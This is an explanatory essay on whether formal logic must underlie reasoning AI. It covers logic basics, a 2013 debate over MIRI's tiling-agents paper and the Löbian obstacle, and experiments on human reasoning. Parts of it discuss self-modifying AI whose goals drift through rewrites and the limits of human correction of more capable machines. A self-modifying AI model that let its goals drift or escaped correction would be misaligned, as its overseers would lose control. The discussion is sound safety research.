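# Is formal mathematical logic a necessary foundation for AI systems that reason?

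## What formal logic is, and what it could mean to build on it

Formal logic is the study of exactly defined languages and the rules that determine, by form alone, which of their sentences follow from which. It belongs to mathematics and philosophy, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), it is also a central branch of computer science. Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn on it for most of the field's history. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, have gone further and claimed that building a reasoning machine safely requires a formal theory of reasoning, and that mathematical logic, with its extensions, is the only such theory we have. Critics answer that people reason without formal logic, that engineers often build useful things before they understand them, and that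 probability, learning theory and experiment are at least as good candidates for a foundation. Judging between these views requires a few concepts from logic and clear definitions of "foundation" and "necessary".

### A formal system in four lines

A formal system consists of a language, axioms (the sentences one starts from) and rules of inference, which yield new sentences from old ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, there must be a mechanical way to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A clerk or a computer can therefore check a finished proof line by line without knowing what the proof is about. A system can have infinitely many axioms, as Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of the whole numbers, does, as long as there is a mechanical way to recognize them.

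First-order logic is the usual example. Below, "classical logic" means the classical version of it. Its language has names for individual things, letters for properties and relations, and a few fixed symbols: → for "if … then", ¬ for "not", and ∀ for "for every". "First-order" means that "for every" ranges only over things, not over their properties. The grammar gives each formula only one reading. The English sentence "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy" has two readings, but in the formal language brackets show which one is meant.

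Let S stand for "is a swan", W for "is white", and a for one particular bird on a pond. Here is a complete derivation:

1. ∀x(Sx → Wx). Axiom: every swan is white.
2. Sa. Axiom: a is a swan.
3. Sa → Wa. From line 1, since what holds of everything holds of a.
4. Wa. From lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q".

The derivation is correct whether or not it is about birds. If S means "is a square number", W means "is odd" and a is the number 4, the four lines are still a correct derivation, but the conclusion is false because line 1 is false.

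### Soundness, completeness, and what Gödel's theorem leaves undecided

Logicians call such a reading an interpretation. It specifies a collection of things, and assigns one of them to each name and a set of them to each property letter. An argument is valid if no interpretation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. The swan argument is valid because if everything in the set S is also in the set W, and a is in S, then a is in W, whatever the sets are.

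Derivation means manipulating symbols by rules, while validity means truth under every interpretation, so it takes a proof to show that the derivable arguments are exactly the valid ones. Soundness is the theorem that every derivable argument is valid, which means that no derivation leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Completeness is the converse, that every valid argument has a derivation. Kurt Gödel proved completeness for first-order logic in his 1929 dissertation, two years before he published his better-known incompleteness theorems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. Soundness is more useful to an engineer, because checking the finite list of lines in a derivation is enough to establish that the argument holds under infinitely many interpretations. It doesn't guarantee that the axioms are true.

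A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system in which one can do a modest amount of arithmetic has sentences in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Such a sentence is undecided only relative to that system, because another system can prove it, if only by taking it as an axiom.

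For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misunderstanding to describe the incompleteness theorem, as people often do, as the discovery of truths that nobody can prove. The word "complete" also has a different meaning here. In the completeness theorem it means that the rules suffice for every valid argument, whereas a set of axioms is complete in the incompleteness theorem's sense if every sentence in its language can be proved or disproved from it. The two swan axioms are incomplete in this sense because they leave open the colour of any other bird, but further axioms could fill that gap. For arithmetic, no mechanically recognizable list of further axioms can fill the gap unless the list is inconsistent. Some branches of mathematics don't have this problem. Alfred Tarski showed, for example, that the first-order theory of Euclidean geometry is complete. A related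 result, Löb's theorem, limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, which is a problem for machines that must verify that their successors are reliable.

### Why a new fact never removes an old conclusion

Suppose somebody at the pond finds that the bird is black. We record this with two more axioms, Ba (the bird is black) and ∀x(Bx → ¬Wx) (nothing black is white). Does it still follow that the bird is white?

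In classical logic, nothing happens to it. Lines 1 to 4 are still there and each step is still correct. This property is monotonicity: as the axioms grow, the stock of conclusions can grow and can never shrink. Textbooks prove it as the rule of weakening, which lets one add premises at will. The reason is easy to see from the side of interpretations. A valid conclusion is true in every interpretation that makes the premises true. A further premise can only strike some of those interpretations off the list, and the conclusion remains true in all that are left. (Nonmonotonic logics, which AI researchers devised for everyday reasoning, give the property up.)

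The enlarged system is inconsistent, though. The two new axioms imply that the bird is not white, so the system now proves a sentence and its negation, and in classical logic every sentence follows from such a pair. For example, one can prove that the pond is full of wine by assuming that it is not. By weakening, the contradictory pair is still derivable under this assumption. The rules allow one to reject any assumption under which a contradiction is derivable, so one rejects this one and concludes that the pond is full of wine. Most people at the pond would instead stop believing one of the things they started with.

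### Harman: implication and the revision of belief

The philosopher Gilbert Harman centred his account of logic on this difference. In *Logic and Reasoning* (1984), he objected to a habit of identifying reasoning with proof. A proof traces what follows from what, while reasoning, in his account, is a procedure for changing one's view and can remove beliefs as well as add them. Modus ponens has no exceptions, but it is not a rule about belief. The nearest rule about belief would be that someone who believes P and "if P then Q" may come to believe Q, and that rule has many exceptions.

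Suppose someone believes P and "if P then Q", and then comes to believe that Q is false. These three beliefs cannot all be true, so the person has to give up at least one of them. If a bird at a pond seems to contradict a generalization about swans, a zoologist might drop the generalization, a beginner might decide that the bird isn't a swan, and someone out at dusk might distrust the light. Each of them ends up with consistent beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which response is right.

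Harman had further reasons for keeping the two subjects apart. Every belief has endless consequences, most of them trivial, and it would be irrational to fill a finite memory with them. He also thought that the advice to avoid inconsistency has exceptions. A person who discovers a contradiction among her beliefs, and has no time to trace its source, may do best to live with it and keep it isolated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* adds two cases that support this separation. In the first, an arithmetical statement follows from axioms a person believes, but its shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. It seems absurd that the person ought to believe the statement already. In the second, the preface paradox, an author has checked and believes every claim in her book, but her long experience of books leads her to believe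 that it contains an error. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet it is hard to say what she has done wrong.

Philosophers have replied in two main ways. Some think Harman's picture of logic is too narrow, because some formal theories of belief revision do allow conclusions to be withdrawn. Others accept the separation and look for what John MacFarlane called a bridge principle, a general rule that links facts about implication to norms about belief. *Consequence and normative guidance* defends this second approach. The crudest bridge principle is "believe whatever your beliefs imply", and the black swan example shows that it fails. A more careful one is "do not believe the premises of a valid argument while disbelieving its conclusion". This suits the person at the pond, because it rules out that combination without saying which belief to change. But the author with her preface still violates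 it. Harman himself tried to build a theory in which logic had a special role in reasoning and judged the attempt a failure, but he admitted to feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that there must be such a role.

A program that only derives consequences from its axioms does not yet reason in Harman's sense. It also needs a policy for deciding which consequences are worth deriving and which premises to drop when they conflict with its observations. Whether anyone can write that policy as a formal theory is a separate, harder question.

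### Four roles that logic might play

"Building on logic" can mean several different things, and an argument for one of them is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

- Logic as a description of how reasoners think. Example: a psychologist proposes that a person who concludes "that bird is white" has gone through lines 3 and 4 in her head.
- Logic as the language a machine thinks in. Example: a program stores lines 1 and 2 as sentences, applies modus ponens, and prints line 4.
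- Logic as the designers' theory of the machine. Example: engineers prove that a route planner always finds the shortest route, although the planner itself holds nothing but tables of distances.
- Logic as a check on the machine's output. Example: a program that nobody trusts writes out a proof, and a small second program checks every line of it.

The idea that logic describes how people actually think has limited support in the tradition. Immanuel Kant held that logic teaches how the understanding ought to proceed, not how it does, and Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, took a similar view. Of the present-day views described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one treats logical form as the underlying structure of correct reasoning, and another treats a formal language as a mathematical model of such reasoning, accurate in some respects and simplified in others,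 as Bohr's model of the atom is. Neither view implies that people usually reason correctly, or that they do it by writing formulas in their minds.

AI researchers have long distinguished a machine's language from its designers' theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the researcher Robert C. Moore separated three uses of logic, as a tool of analysis, as a way to represent knowledge, and as a programming language. Designers do the analysis, so only the other two uses put logic inside the machine. Programs also differ in how far they use logic in these ways. MYCIN, an early program that reasoned about bacterial infections, ran on a large body of procedural rules and had no separate statement of background facts such as the classification of the organisms. Later programs of this kind stored general facts separately, which made the programs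 easier to modify and let them explain their conclusions.

A designers' theory can be exact even if the machine matches it only roughly. For example, logic can specify which computations each program in a programming language should produce. A compiler, which translates those programs into instructions a computer can run, may miss some of these computations or get some wrong and still be useful because it comes close.

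Evidence about one role may therefore not bear on another. If experiments showed that people hardly ever use modus ponens, that would be strong evidence against logic as a description of how people think. It would not affect a program that checks proofs, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how someone found it.

### Two senses of "necessary"

The word "necessary" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody can build a reasoning system without logic, or that without logic nobody can know what the system will conclude, when it will fail, or whether it will keep behaving as it did in tests. A brewer who has never heard of yeast can make good beer all his life, but he will struggle to explain why this year's batch went sour or predict whether next year's will.

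John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made a claim of the first kind, about the designers' theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that formalizing a reasoning problem in logic helps researchers understand it, and that without such understanding they will fail to implement a solution. He did not insist that the finished program use logic. The rival method, according to the same entry, is to let a system learn or evolve the desired behaviour, but the result might be too complex for anyone to understand conceptually.

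That remark separates the two senses. A single working machine built by the rival method would refute the claim that one cannot build a reasoner without a logical theory of reasoning. The claim about knowledge would still stand, and would be more pressing, because there would now be a reasoner that nobody understands. To refute that claim, a critic would have to show that something else, such as testing, statistics or a theory from another field, can give as much assurance as the stakes require. A maker of film recommendations can accept a known error rate, but someone about to hand over control of a power grid may want to rule out certain failures altogether.

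Proof is the natural tool for ruling things out, but it has the same limit as in the earlier example of the number 4. A proof about a machine starts from axioms that describe the machine and its surroundings. If one of those axioms is false, like "every swan is white", the proof can be valid and the machine can still do what the proof ruled out.

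## The 2013 dispute: must the designers of a reasoner start from logic?

On 6 June 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted a draft paper for comment on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of very capable AI, and had done the research with Marcello Herreshoff. The post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, drew more than 250 comments. In many of them, people discussed why anyone who wants to build a safe reasoning machine should begin with mathematical logic, a broader question than the paper's own.

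The paper concerns machines that rewrite themselves or build successors. According to LessWrong's glossary entry *Tiling Agents*, the difficulty is how the first agent can trust its descendants to keep similar goals. If all of them reason in one formal system, the first agent must prove that whatever its descendants conclude will be true. Löb's theorem stands in the way of such proofs, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

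Yudkowsky claimed less for logic than some of his defenders did. He wrote that first-order logic fits most real environments poorly, and that he chose it because logicians already had standard tools for stating, within a formal system, facts about that system's own proofs. He did not expect the obstacle to block AI or the paper's formalism to suit a real machine. He wanted to give the subject its first exact problem. Other commenters made the stronger claim that logic is the only way to a safe reasoner. They were answering Jonah Sinick, who had a doctorate in pure mathematics and said he was not acquainted with AI problems.

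### The argument from understanding

Sinick had asked why anyone would think that reasoning requires mathematical logic. One defender replied that people reason but don't really understand reasoning. The defender added that since ancient times people have tried to understand things by formalizing them, and that the study of logic came from doing this for reasoning. The argument has the following steps.

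1. The machine in question reasons.
2. Whoever builds a reasoner must understand reasoning.
3. To understand reasoning is to have a formal theory of it.
4. The only formal theory of reasoning that we have is logic, with its extensions.
5. So the designers must start from logic.
6. A machine that improves itself acts as a designer of reasoners, so it must understand reasoning too.
7. No existing formal theory lets a machine reason about its own reasoning without losing power, for instance by having to give each successor a weaker proof system than its own.
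8. So somebody must extend logic until it does.

The defender called the combination of premises 2 and 6 a "double need" and added that there was no viable alternative. Premise 3 is not explicit in the comment, but the step from "understand" to "logic" depends on it.

The comment also gives two different reasons for premise 2. One is that builders who don't understand reasoning won't know what they are getting, and the other is that what they build won't work. These are again the two senses of "necessary", the first about knowledge and the second about building, and several of the objections weaken only one of them.

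### People reason without logic

Sinick's first objection was that humans are the most intelligent beings we know of, and they don't use mathematical logic. This would refute the claim that a reasoner must think in logic, but that claim is not part of the argument from understanding, whose premises 2 to 5 are about the designers. Similarly, people digest food without knowing any chemistry, but it doesn't follow that a company could design an artificial stomach without knowing any.

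Evolution strengthens the objection, because it produced human reasoners without any theory. A reasoner can therefore arise without anyone understanding reasoning, so premise 2 is false as a universal claim about building. The example does not refute premise 2 as a claim about knowledge, since evolution involved no builder who knew what was coming. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that many pre-modern people would find modern people monstrous and would say that the future had been lost, because nothing in the way human beings changed had guaranteed that their values would last.

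Yudkowsky had a separate reason for discounting the human example, which bears on premise 6. People learn new habits, but they don't edit their own brains circuit by circuit, let alone billions of times in a row. The fact that human reasoning copes with the changes people do make is therefore weak evidence that equally good reasoning would cope with billions of direct edits. Sinick asked why an AI would need billions of modifications when people don't. Another participant answered informally that hardly any new software is close to perfect, so the first general AI will need improving, and once it is considerably cleverer than its makers, it would make little sense for them to do the improving. This gives a reason to expect many self-modifications, but it doesn't support a number anywhere near billions, and it ignores the possibility that people keep approving or rejecting the changes a machine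 proposes.

### A window shade and the Chinese economy

Sinick then objected that premise 2 seems to be an instance of a general rule that to build something that does X, one must understand X, or one won't know what one is getting. He said this rule has easy counterexamples. Someone who has no idea how a window shade blocks light can still make one and know that it will block light. He asked why AI should be different.

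The defender of the argument from understanding didn't answer this, but there is an answer. The maker of a shade can check that it works by hanging it up and looking. That test covers nearly everything the shade will have to do, tomorrow's sunlight is much like today's, and a bad shade ruins only a night's sleep. None of this is safe to assume about a machine that people want precisely for problems they haven't thought through, because tests may miss the cases that matter most. Yudkowsky rejected statistical testing for self-modifications that could end in catastrophe, partly for this reason and partly because small chances of failure add up over many modifications.

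The window shade is a counterexample to the general rule, but not to a narrower one: people who don't understand a system don't know what they are getting if they can't sample the behaviour that matters before relying on it. Whether they can do this with advanced AI is a question of fact, and designers might be able to make it possible, for example by restricting what a machine may do until they have watched it for some time.

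Sinick's other analogy was the Chinese economy, which he argued improves itself and can be regarded as having the goal of maximizing gross domestic product. In principle it could drift towards some random goal, but he said it had kept to this one fairly well, and better as time went on. He asked why it should be harder for an AI to keep its goal.

Yudkowsky replied to an earlier use of the same example that if somebody showed how one economy could build another while all prices remained tied to a fixed set of prices on things valued for themselves, he would consider it an interesting new approach to preserving goals. So he wanted an exact account of the mechanism, whether it came from logic or another field. That is a fair reply to the charge of favouring logic, but it doesn't explain why preserving goals should need an exact account when an economy works without one.

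The economy seems a poor guide for a different reason, which is that it has no goals apart from those of the people in it. Growth continues because officials, firms and households want its results, and when growth falters they can see the figures and change their behaviour. This correction can be slow, as Sinick himself mentioned that the Chinese economy had stagnated for a long time before its recent decades of growth. MIRI was worried about a machine more capable than the people overseeing it, and it is doubtful that anyone outside such a machine could step in. The analogy does show that a self-improving system can keep developing in the intended direction without a theorem guaranteeing that it will, as long as something outside the system keeps correcting it.

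### Why logic, and not physics or neural networks?

Sinick mainly asked why he should favour mathematical logic over game theory, solid-state physics or neural networks. The choice seemed to him a non sequitur, and he gave it some weight only because other people believed in it.

Some of the answers Sinick got were about those people. One commenter argued that Yudkowsky was clever, had worked on the subject for about ten years, and had convinced others who were in a position to judge. Sinick compared this to the physicist Roger Penrose's views on consciousness, which most of the site's readers rejected despite his achievements, often without having read his arguments in detail. He also listed reasons people might have come to believe the claim whether or not it was true: the problems were interesting, working on them made people part of a community, and those who worried about human extinction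 saw few other things to do.

One commenter gave a better answer, based on model theory, the branch of logic that studies which interpretations make which sentences true. The commenter argued that an AI has to reach conclusions about the state of the world, including itself, and that model theory deals with exactly this relation between sentences and what they describe. The commenter accepted that physics underlies every machine, but said that explaining a mind from the physics of its parts would take more computing power than anybody has. The commenter declined to discuss neural networks, the technology behind today's leading systems.

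A complexity theorist in the thread made a more modest case for logic. The theorist would be surprised if machines spent much of their ordinary thinking on proving interesting statements, but considered logic a natural place to start for saying anything formal about thought, because it is the most expressive exact language anyone knows. This argument supports logic as a designers' theory, but not premise 4, that there is no other theory. Yudkowsky himself recommended Judea Pearl's book on probabilistic reasoning to Sinick as a model of useful formalization.

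### Do the integers have only one model?

When Sinick repeated that people don't use mathematical logic, the commenter who had brought up model theory replied that people had no choice in inventing the integers, because the theory of the integers has only one model, "up to isomorphism and cardinality". A model of a set of axioms is an interpretation that makes them all true. Two models are isomorphic if one can pair off their elements so that sums, products and order correspond, which means they have the same mathematical structure. Cardinality is the number of elements. The commenter then generalized that a mind's ontology, meaning the kinds of things it takes the world to contain, falls under mathematical logic even if the mind never used logic to form it.

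For first-order arithmetic the mathematical claim is false. Peano arithmetic remains consistent if we add a new name, c, and infinitely many axioms: c is greater than 0, c is greater than 1, c is greater than 2, and so on. A derivation of a contradiction would have finitely many lines, so it would use only finitely many of the new axioms, say none beyond "c is greater than 1,000". But all the axioms in that derivation are true of the ordinary whole numbers if c stands for 1,001, and no contradiction can be derived from true axioms.

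By the completeness theorem, every consistent set of first-order axioms has a model. In a model of the enlarged system, c stands for something greater than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. No ordinary number can correspond to c, so this model of Peano arithmetic is not a copy of the ordinary numbers. Logicians call such models nonstandard. The commenter's claim fails even with the qualification about cardinality, because some nonstandard models have as many elements as the standard one. Adding more first-order axioms doesn't help either, because the same proof works even when the axioms include every first-order sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers.

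Elsewhere in the same thread, in a technical exchange about the paper's footnotes, someone gave an even simpler example. Robinson arithmetic is a weak first-order theory of the whole numbers, without Peano's axioms of induction. Take the ordinary numbers and add one object, ω, that is its own successor. Let any sum or product involving ω equal ω, except that multiplying by 0 gives 0. Robinson's axioms are all still true, even though one "number" now comes directly after itself.

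The claim is true in second-order arithmetic, where "for every" can range over properties as well as things. Its single induction axiom covers every property. If 0 has a property, and the successor of each number that has it also has it, then all numbers have it. One such property is being reachable from 0 by counting up finitely many steps. Zero has it, and it passes from each number to the next, so everything in the model has it. This rules out stray objects like c or ω and makes all models copies of one another. First-order arithmetic cannot rule out such objects, because its induction axioms cover only the properties that a formula of its language can define, and no formula defines this one.

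Designers can use second-order arithmetic to say exactly which numbers they mean, but they can't give a machine a procedure that derives everything that follows from the axioms. Since the axioms have only one model, each sentence of arithmetic is either true in that model, and follows from the axioms, or false in it, and its negation follows. A procedure that derived everything that follows would therefore prove or disprove every sentence of arithmetic, and the first incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system.

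The reply gives very little support for starting from logic. Even where the uniqueness result holds, it doesn't explain how people acquired the concept of number. As the commenter conceded, people counted for thousands of years before the axioms of arithmetic existed. Numbers are also an unusually favourable example, because no known axioms fix the concepts of "river" or "harm" in this way. The reply's point about limits still holds. If a machine's beliefs are the theorems of a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, then the theorems of Gödel and Löb apply to it, whatever else it believes and however its makers arrived at the design.

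Sinick replied that one could equally say that a mind's ontology falls under particle physics, chemistry, neurobiology or evolutionary psychology. His opponent answered that logic is different because we can prove theorems that will hold for whatever ontology an AI comes up with. Sinick thought this argument would equally support using logic to build a successful marriage, fly an aeroplane or write a political speech. His opponent found the comparison absurd and said that we can learn nothing about marriage from logic except that marriage is a relation that can take a varying number of terms.

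The commenter seems to concede more in that answer than they intended. Theorems that hold under every ontology hold for both safe and dangerous machines. Telling the two apart requires axioms about the particular machine and its surroundings, and logic does not supply those.

### Ten billion possible designs

Sinick's most considered objection was that people might eventually build a general AI in so many unrelated ways that research on any one model of it had a tiny chance of being relevant. In his view, defenders of the paper had to show that its model was more than just one of, say, 10^10 designs with similar probabilities. His examples of alternatives again included the Chinese economy, along with a chess program that adjusts the weights it gives to features of a position by checking which weights win more games. He guessed, without much confidence, that the first general AI would resemble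 a human mind in having many interacting specialized modules and no mathematically defined goal.

He preferred to wait. He pointed out that the engineers who designed the first bridges also faced trillions of combinations of materials and features, but a discovery such as "this material is too weak for any design" ruled out a huge number of them. He argued that experiments would narrow the range of AI designs in the same way, and that safety research would become much more tractable when people could see what the first general AI was going to look like.

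Yudkowsky thought the same argument would imply that nobody could have made any progress in the previous sixty years of AI research, since every new program is one of countless possible programs. Research works because ideas carry over from one design to another, unlike guesses at a single password out of ten billion.

Their real disagreement was over the share of possible designs to which a result would apply, because that share, rather than the number of designs, determines how likely the result is to be relevant. If there are 10^10 equally likely designs and a result applies to exactly one of them, the chance that it will be relevant is one in ten billion. If it applies to a tenth of them, the chance is one in ten, and would be the same if there were 10^20 designs. Nobody in the thread estimated this share for the results in Yudkowsky's paper. It is probably larger for a result about any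 machine that reasons about its own future decisions than for a result about machines that act only on proofs.

Sinick was not persuaded that ideas had carried over. He believed that AI had advanced in chess, translation and speech recognition without producing any research programme with a reasonable chance of leading to general intelligence, and he said he would have to reconsider his position entirely if he was wrong about this. The two settled for an agreed summary of their disagreement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom another participant consulted, also doubted that anyone could know what would help, but his doubt rested on expecting AI to be probably centuries away. He said his view of the most pressing tasks would almost certainly be different if he gave significant weight to AI arriving within a few decades.

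### Beckstead's dilemma

Nick Beckstead raised an objection that does not depend on how many designs there are. He argued that if a machine needs some piece of theory about reasoning to work well, ordinary developers will find that their machines fail without it and will work it out. If machines can work well without the theory, nobody needs it. Either way, people concerned with safety have no reason to develop it in advance. As support, Beckstead cited evolution, which produced humans who seem able to reason about changing themselves without encountering anything like the Löbian obstacle. If evolution could do this, he expected that AI developers could too.

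Wei Dai, another participant, sharpened the first half of the dilemma. He argued that a machine that acts only on proofs and can't trust its own later conclusions can't carry out even the simplest plan, let alone rewrite itself, because it can't rule out that its future self will do something crazy. Any project that produces a capable machine must have solved this problem somehow, and Dai asked why the same solution wouldn't cover self-modification.

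Benja Fallenstein, who defended the research, answered that "somehow" is not good enough. Evolution had to make creatures that can predict their own behaviour tolerably well, but not creatures reliable enough to keep their goals intact through an enormous number of self-modifications. Fallenstein imagined a machine that occasionally goes wrong as it rewrites itself. Its developers correct it every 50,000 rewrites or so, until it is clever enough to solve the problem itself. Its goals are then stable, but they are whatever goals it happened to have at that moment. The result may be a disaster even though the developers fixed every failure they noticed.

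Wei Dai replied that if humans, who lack a solution, can design a machine that has one, then a first machine without a solution might design a second machine with one. Fallenstein thought this would help only if the first machine was already much better at AI design than the human team, since otherwise it would take about as many years to solve the problem as the humans would.

The dilemma assumes that whatever a machine needs to be safe, it also needs to function, so developers will notice if it is missing while there is still time to act. Fallenstein's scenario describes how that assumption could fail, but doesn't show that it is likely to. In the scenario, a machine without the theory would break down repeatedly as it rewrote itself, which Fallenstein considered an outside possibility.

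### Christiano: useful even if unnecessary

Paul Christiano, who had helped to refine the paper's results at a MIRI workshop, gave Beckstead a different answer. He argued that Beckstead's reasoning would also have discouraged the formalization of logic, which was among the most valuable developments in the history of mathematics. Someone could have said at the time that evolution produced reasoners without a formalized system of deduction, so people who build thinking machines would also manage without one, and nobody needed to formalize deduction.

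Beckstead replied that the parallel misstated his argument. He had inferred only that developers would get past an obstacle somehow, as evolution did, not that they would also do it without formal tools. So he had no quarrel with an early logician who hoped that formal logic would help people build a thinking machine, or build one a little sooner. He would have objected only if the logician had claimed that, without this work, people would still build thinking machines but the machines would be broken.

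Christiano accepted much of the dilemma. His best guess was that people would need to understand reasoning well to build powerful agents, and he granted that early theoretical work would make little difference in that case. But he worried that it might be possible to build powerful AI without a good framework for understanding its behaviour, and that people would go ahead and do so. Understanding reasoning would then help them form reasonable expectations about what the system would do, prepare for it and solve safety problems. His example was the deep belief net, an early kind of deep neural network. People who had never heard of proof or probability might conceivably build one by trial and error, but those who understood both would be better placed to reason about how a very powerful one would behave.

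This position is much weaker than the argument from understanding. Christiano gives up premise 2 as a claim about building but keeps a moderate version of it as a claim about knowledge, that theory improves prediction but is not the only source of it. The window shade and Beckstead's dilemma do not refute this weaker claim, but it no longer implies that there is no alternative to logic. Logic has to be compared with every other way of learning what a machine will do, on the resources it requires as well as its results. Christiano also allowed that working directly on the Löbian obstacle might be less productive than studying in general how a reasoner can reason about itself. In the end, Beckstead found it plausible that a good framework for this could matter, but it was still not obvious to him that the obstacle was the place to begin.

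Even within MIRI, people took seriously the possibility that someone would build powerful AI without such a theory. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records an October discussion in which one participant, explaining MIRI's turn to technical research, said the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other specialized algorithms. The participant added that somebody who thought about safety from the beginning would build something with a very different architecture. If that forecast is right, premise 2 holds only as a claim about knowledge.

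### Which premises are open to evidence

Premise 1 only describes the machines in question. Observation alone can't settle premise 3, because it depends partly on how one defines understanding. Evidence can bear on the other premises and on two assumptions the participants made.

- That a reasoner must use logic, which the objection from human reasoning denies. Experiments on how people draw conclusions test this for the one kind of reasoner that existed in 2013.
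- Premise 2, about building, which one working counterexample would refute.
- Premise 2, about knowledge. Here one has to compare how well people predict such a machine from tests alone with how well they predict it when they also have a theory.
- Premise 4. The record of programs written in logic is relevant, and so is what probability, learning theory and experiment have achieved.
- Premise 6. It fails if machines can improve themselves by trial and measurement, as Sinick's chess program does, and remain reliable.
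- Premise 7. This is a mathematical claim, and a theory that let a machine trust its own reasoning without losing power would refute it.
- Beckstead's assumption that developers will run into every serious gap in their understanding because their machines stop working. The failures of actual systems can show whether the dangerous ones are also the ones that developers notice early.

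## How people reason: the evidence from psychology and neuroscience

The objection from human reasoning assumes that people reason well without using formal logic. Both sides mostly took this for granted in 2013. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people reason well and whether they use formal logic, and evidence for one part of the assumption can be evidence against the other. If people fail a simple logic problem, this suggests that they don't use formal logic, but also that they don't reason as well as the objection assumes.

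"Without using formal logic" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people don't consciously apply logical rules, that no logic of any kind describes how they reason, or that even someone building a reasoning system needs no formal theory of reasoning. The experiments are much more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

### Wason's four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that became one of the most famous in the study of deduction. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are A, K, 4 and 7. The proposed rule is "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." Which cards must one turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four cards?

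The answer is A and 7. Only a card that combines a vowel with an odd number breaks the rule, so the A breaks it if there is an odd number on the back, and the 7 breaks it if there is a vowel on the back. The K can't break it, since the rule applies only to vowels. The 4 can't break it either, because the rule allows an even number with any letter.

Fewer than one in ten of Wason's participants chose A and 7, and later experiments with abstract material have mostly had similar results. The usual choices are A and 4, or A alone. Almost everyone sees that the A matters, which takes little more than modus ponens. Few see that the 7 matters, an inference related to modus tollens, the rule that "if P then Q" and "not Q" together imply "not P".

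In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version of the puzzle in which they imagined being police officers enforcing the rule that a person who drinks beer must be over 19. Each card had a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the visible faces were "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16". Nearly three quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. These cards correspond to the A and the 7, so the two puzzles appear to have the same form, and someone who reasoned by form alone would do equally well on both.

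### Belief bias

Familiar content helps people with the drinking problem, but it can also mislead them. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) showed this in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* with 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic. Each student read four short passages written like current-affairs articles and judged whether a conclusion followed. The instructions were to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

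Every passage contained two premises of the form "No A are B" and "Some C are B". These imply that some C are not A, because the Cs that are B can't be A, but they don't imply that some A are not C. For example, the premises might be that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. The conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes" is true in real life, but it doesn't follow from these premises. They would also be true in a world where some cigarettes were cheap and the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. By swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout, the experimenters could give the same form of argument an unbelievable conclusion, "some cigarettes are not addictive".

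The students accepted the four kinds of argument at these rates:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid | 92% | 8% |

The students were right 92% of the time when belief and logic agreed, and 27% of the time when the two conflicted. Logic still had some influence, since students accepted far more unbelievable conclusions when the argument was valid. Of the 13 who rejected the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 11 explained their answer without mentioning both relevant premises, whereas 6 of the 11 who accepted it mentioned both. Given these explanations, Evans and colleagues thought that some students were justifying a prejudiced decision and others were reasoning from the premises.

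Larger samples don't support the idea, suggested by the identical figures for believable conclusions, that people stop reasoning when they like the conclusion. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants who had also rated their confidence. In their statistical model, each argument makes a stronger or weaker impression of validity, and a person accepts it if the impression passes some threshold. A believable conclusion could lower the threshold, so that people accept more valid and invalid arguments alike, or it could make the two kinds harder to tell apart. The reanalysis found that believability did not in general affect how well people told them apart, although this seemed to vary with a person's reasoning ability.

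So people can detect validity, imperfectly, and belief affects what they do with the information. *When fast logic meets slow belief* suggests that this information may be available at an early stage even to people who go on to answer by belief. It also raises the possibility that belief bias is an average over people with different strategies, some of whom answer by validity and others by belief. (Trained language models show similar effects, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.)

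### Rules in the mind, or imagined possibilities

Psychologists disagree about how people reason in these tasks. Lance Rips, and separately Martin Braine and David O'Brien, proposed the theory of mental logic, in which the mind applies a stock of inference rules without the person noticing. Modus ponens is one of these rules but modus tollens is not, so people have to reach a modus tollens conclusion indirectly. They suppose P, derive Q, notice that it contradicts "not Q", and reject P. The theory therefore correctly predicts that modus tollens is slower and less reliable than modus ponens. It also explains the results of the four-card task, because the rules lead directly to the A but only indirectly to the 7.

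Mental logic has more trouble accounting for the effects of content. Its rules depend only on the form of an argument, so they can't by themselves explain why the drinking problem is easy or why believable conclusions are attractive. Its defenders have to attribute these effects to how people interpret the premises before applying the rules, or to how they settle on an answer afterward.

Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models holds that people reason without such rules. Instead, they imagine a possibility in which the premises are true and see what else is true in it. If they are careful, they then look for another possibility that would refute their conclusion. On this theory, people make errors because they imagine too few possibilities. With the four cards, they picture a vowel paired with an even number, so they think of the A and the 4 but not the 7. An under-age drinker is easy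 to imagine, so they do think of the 16-year-old.

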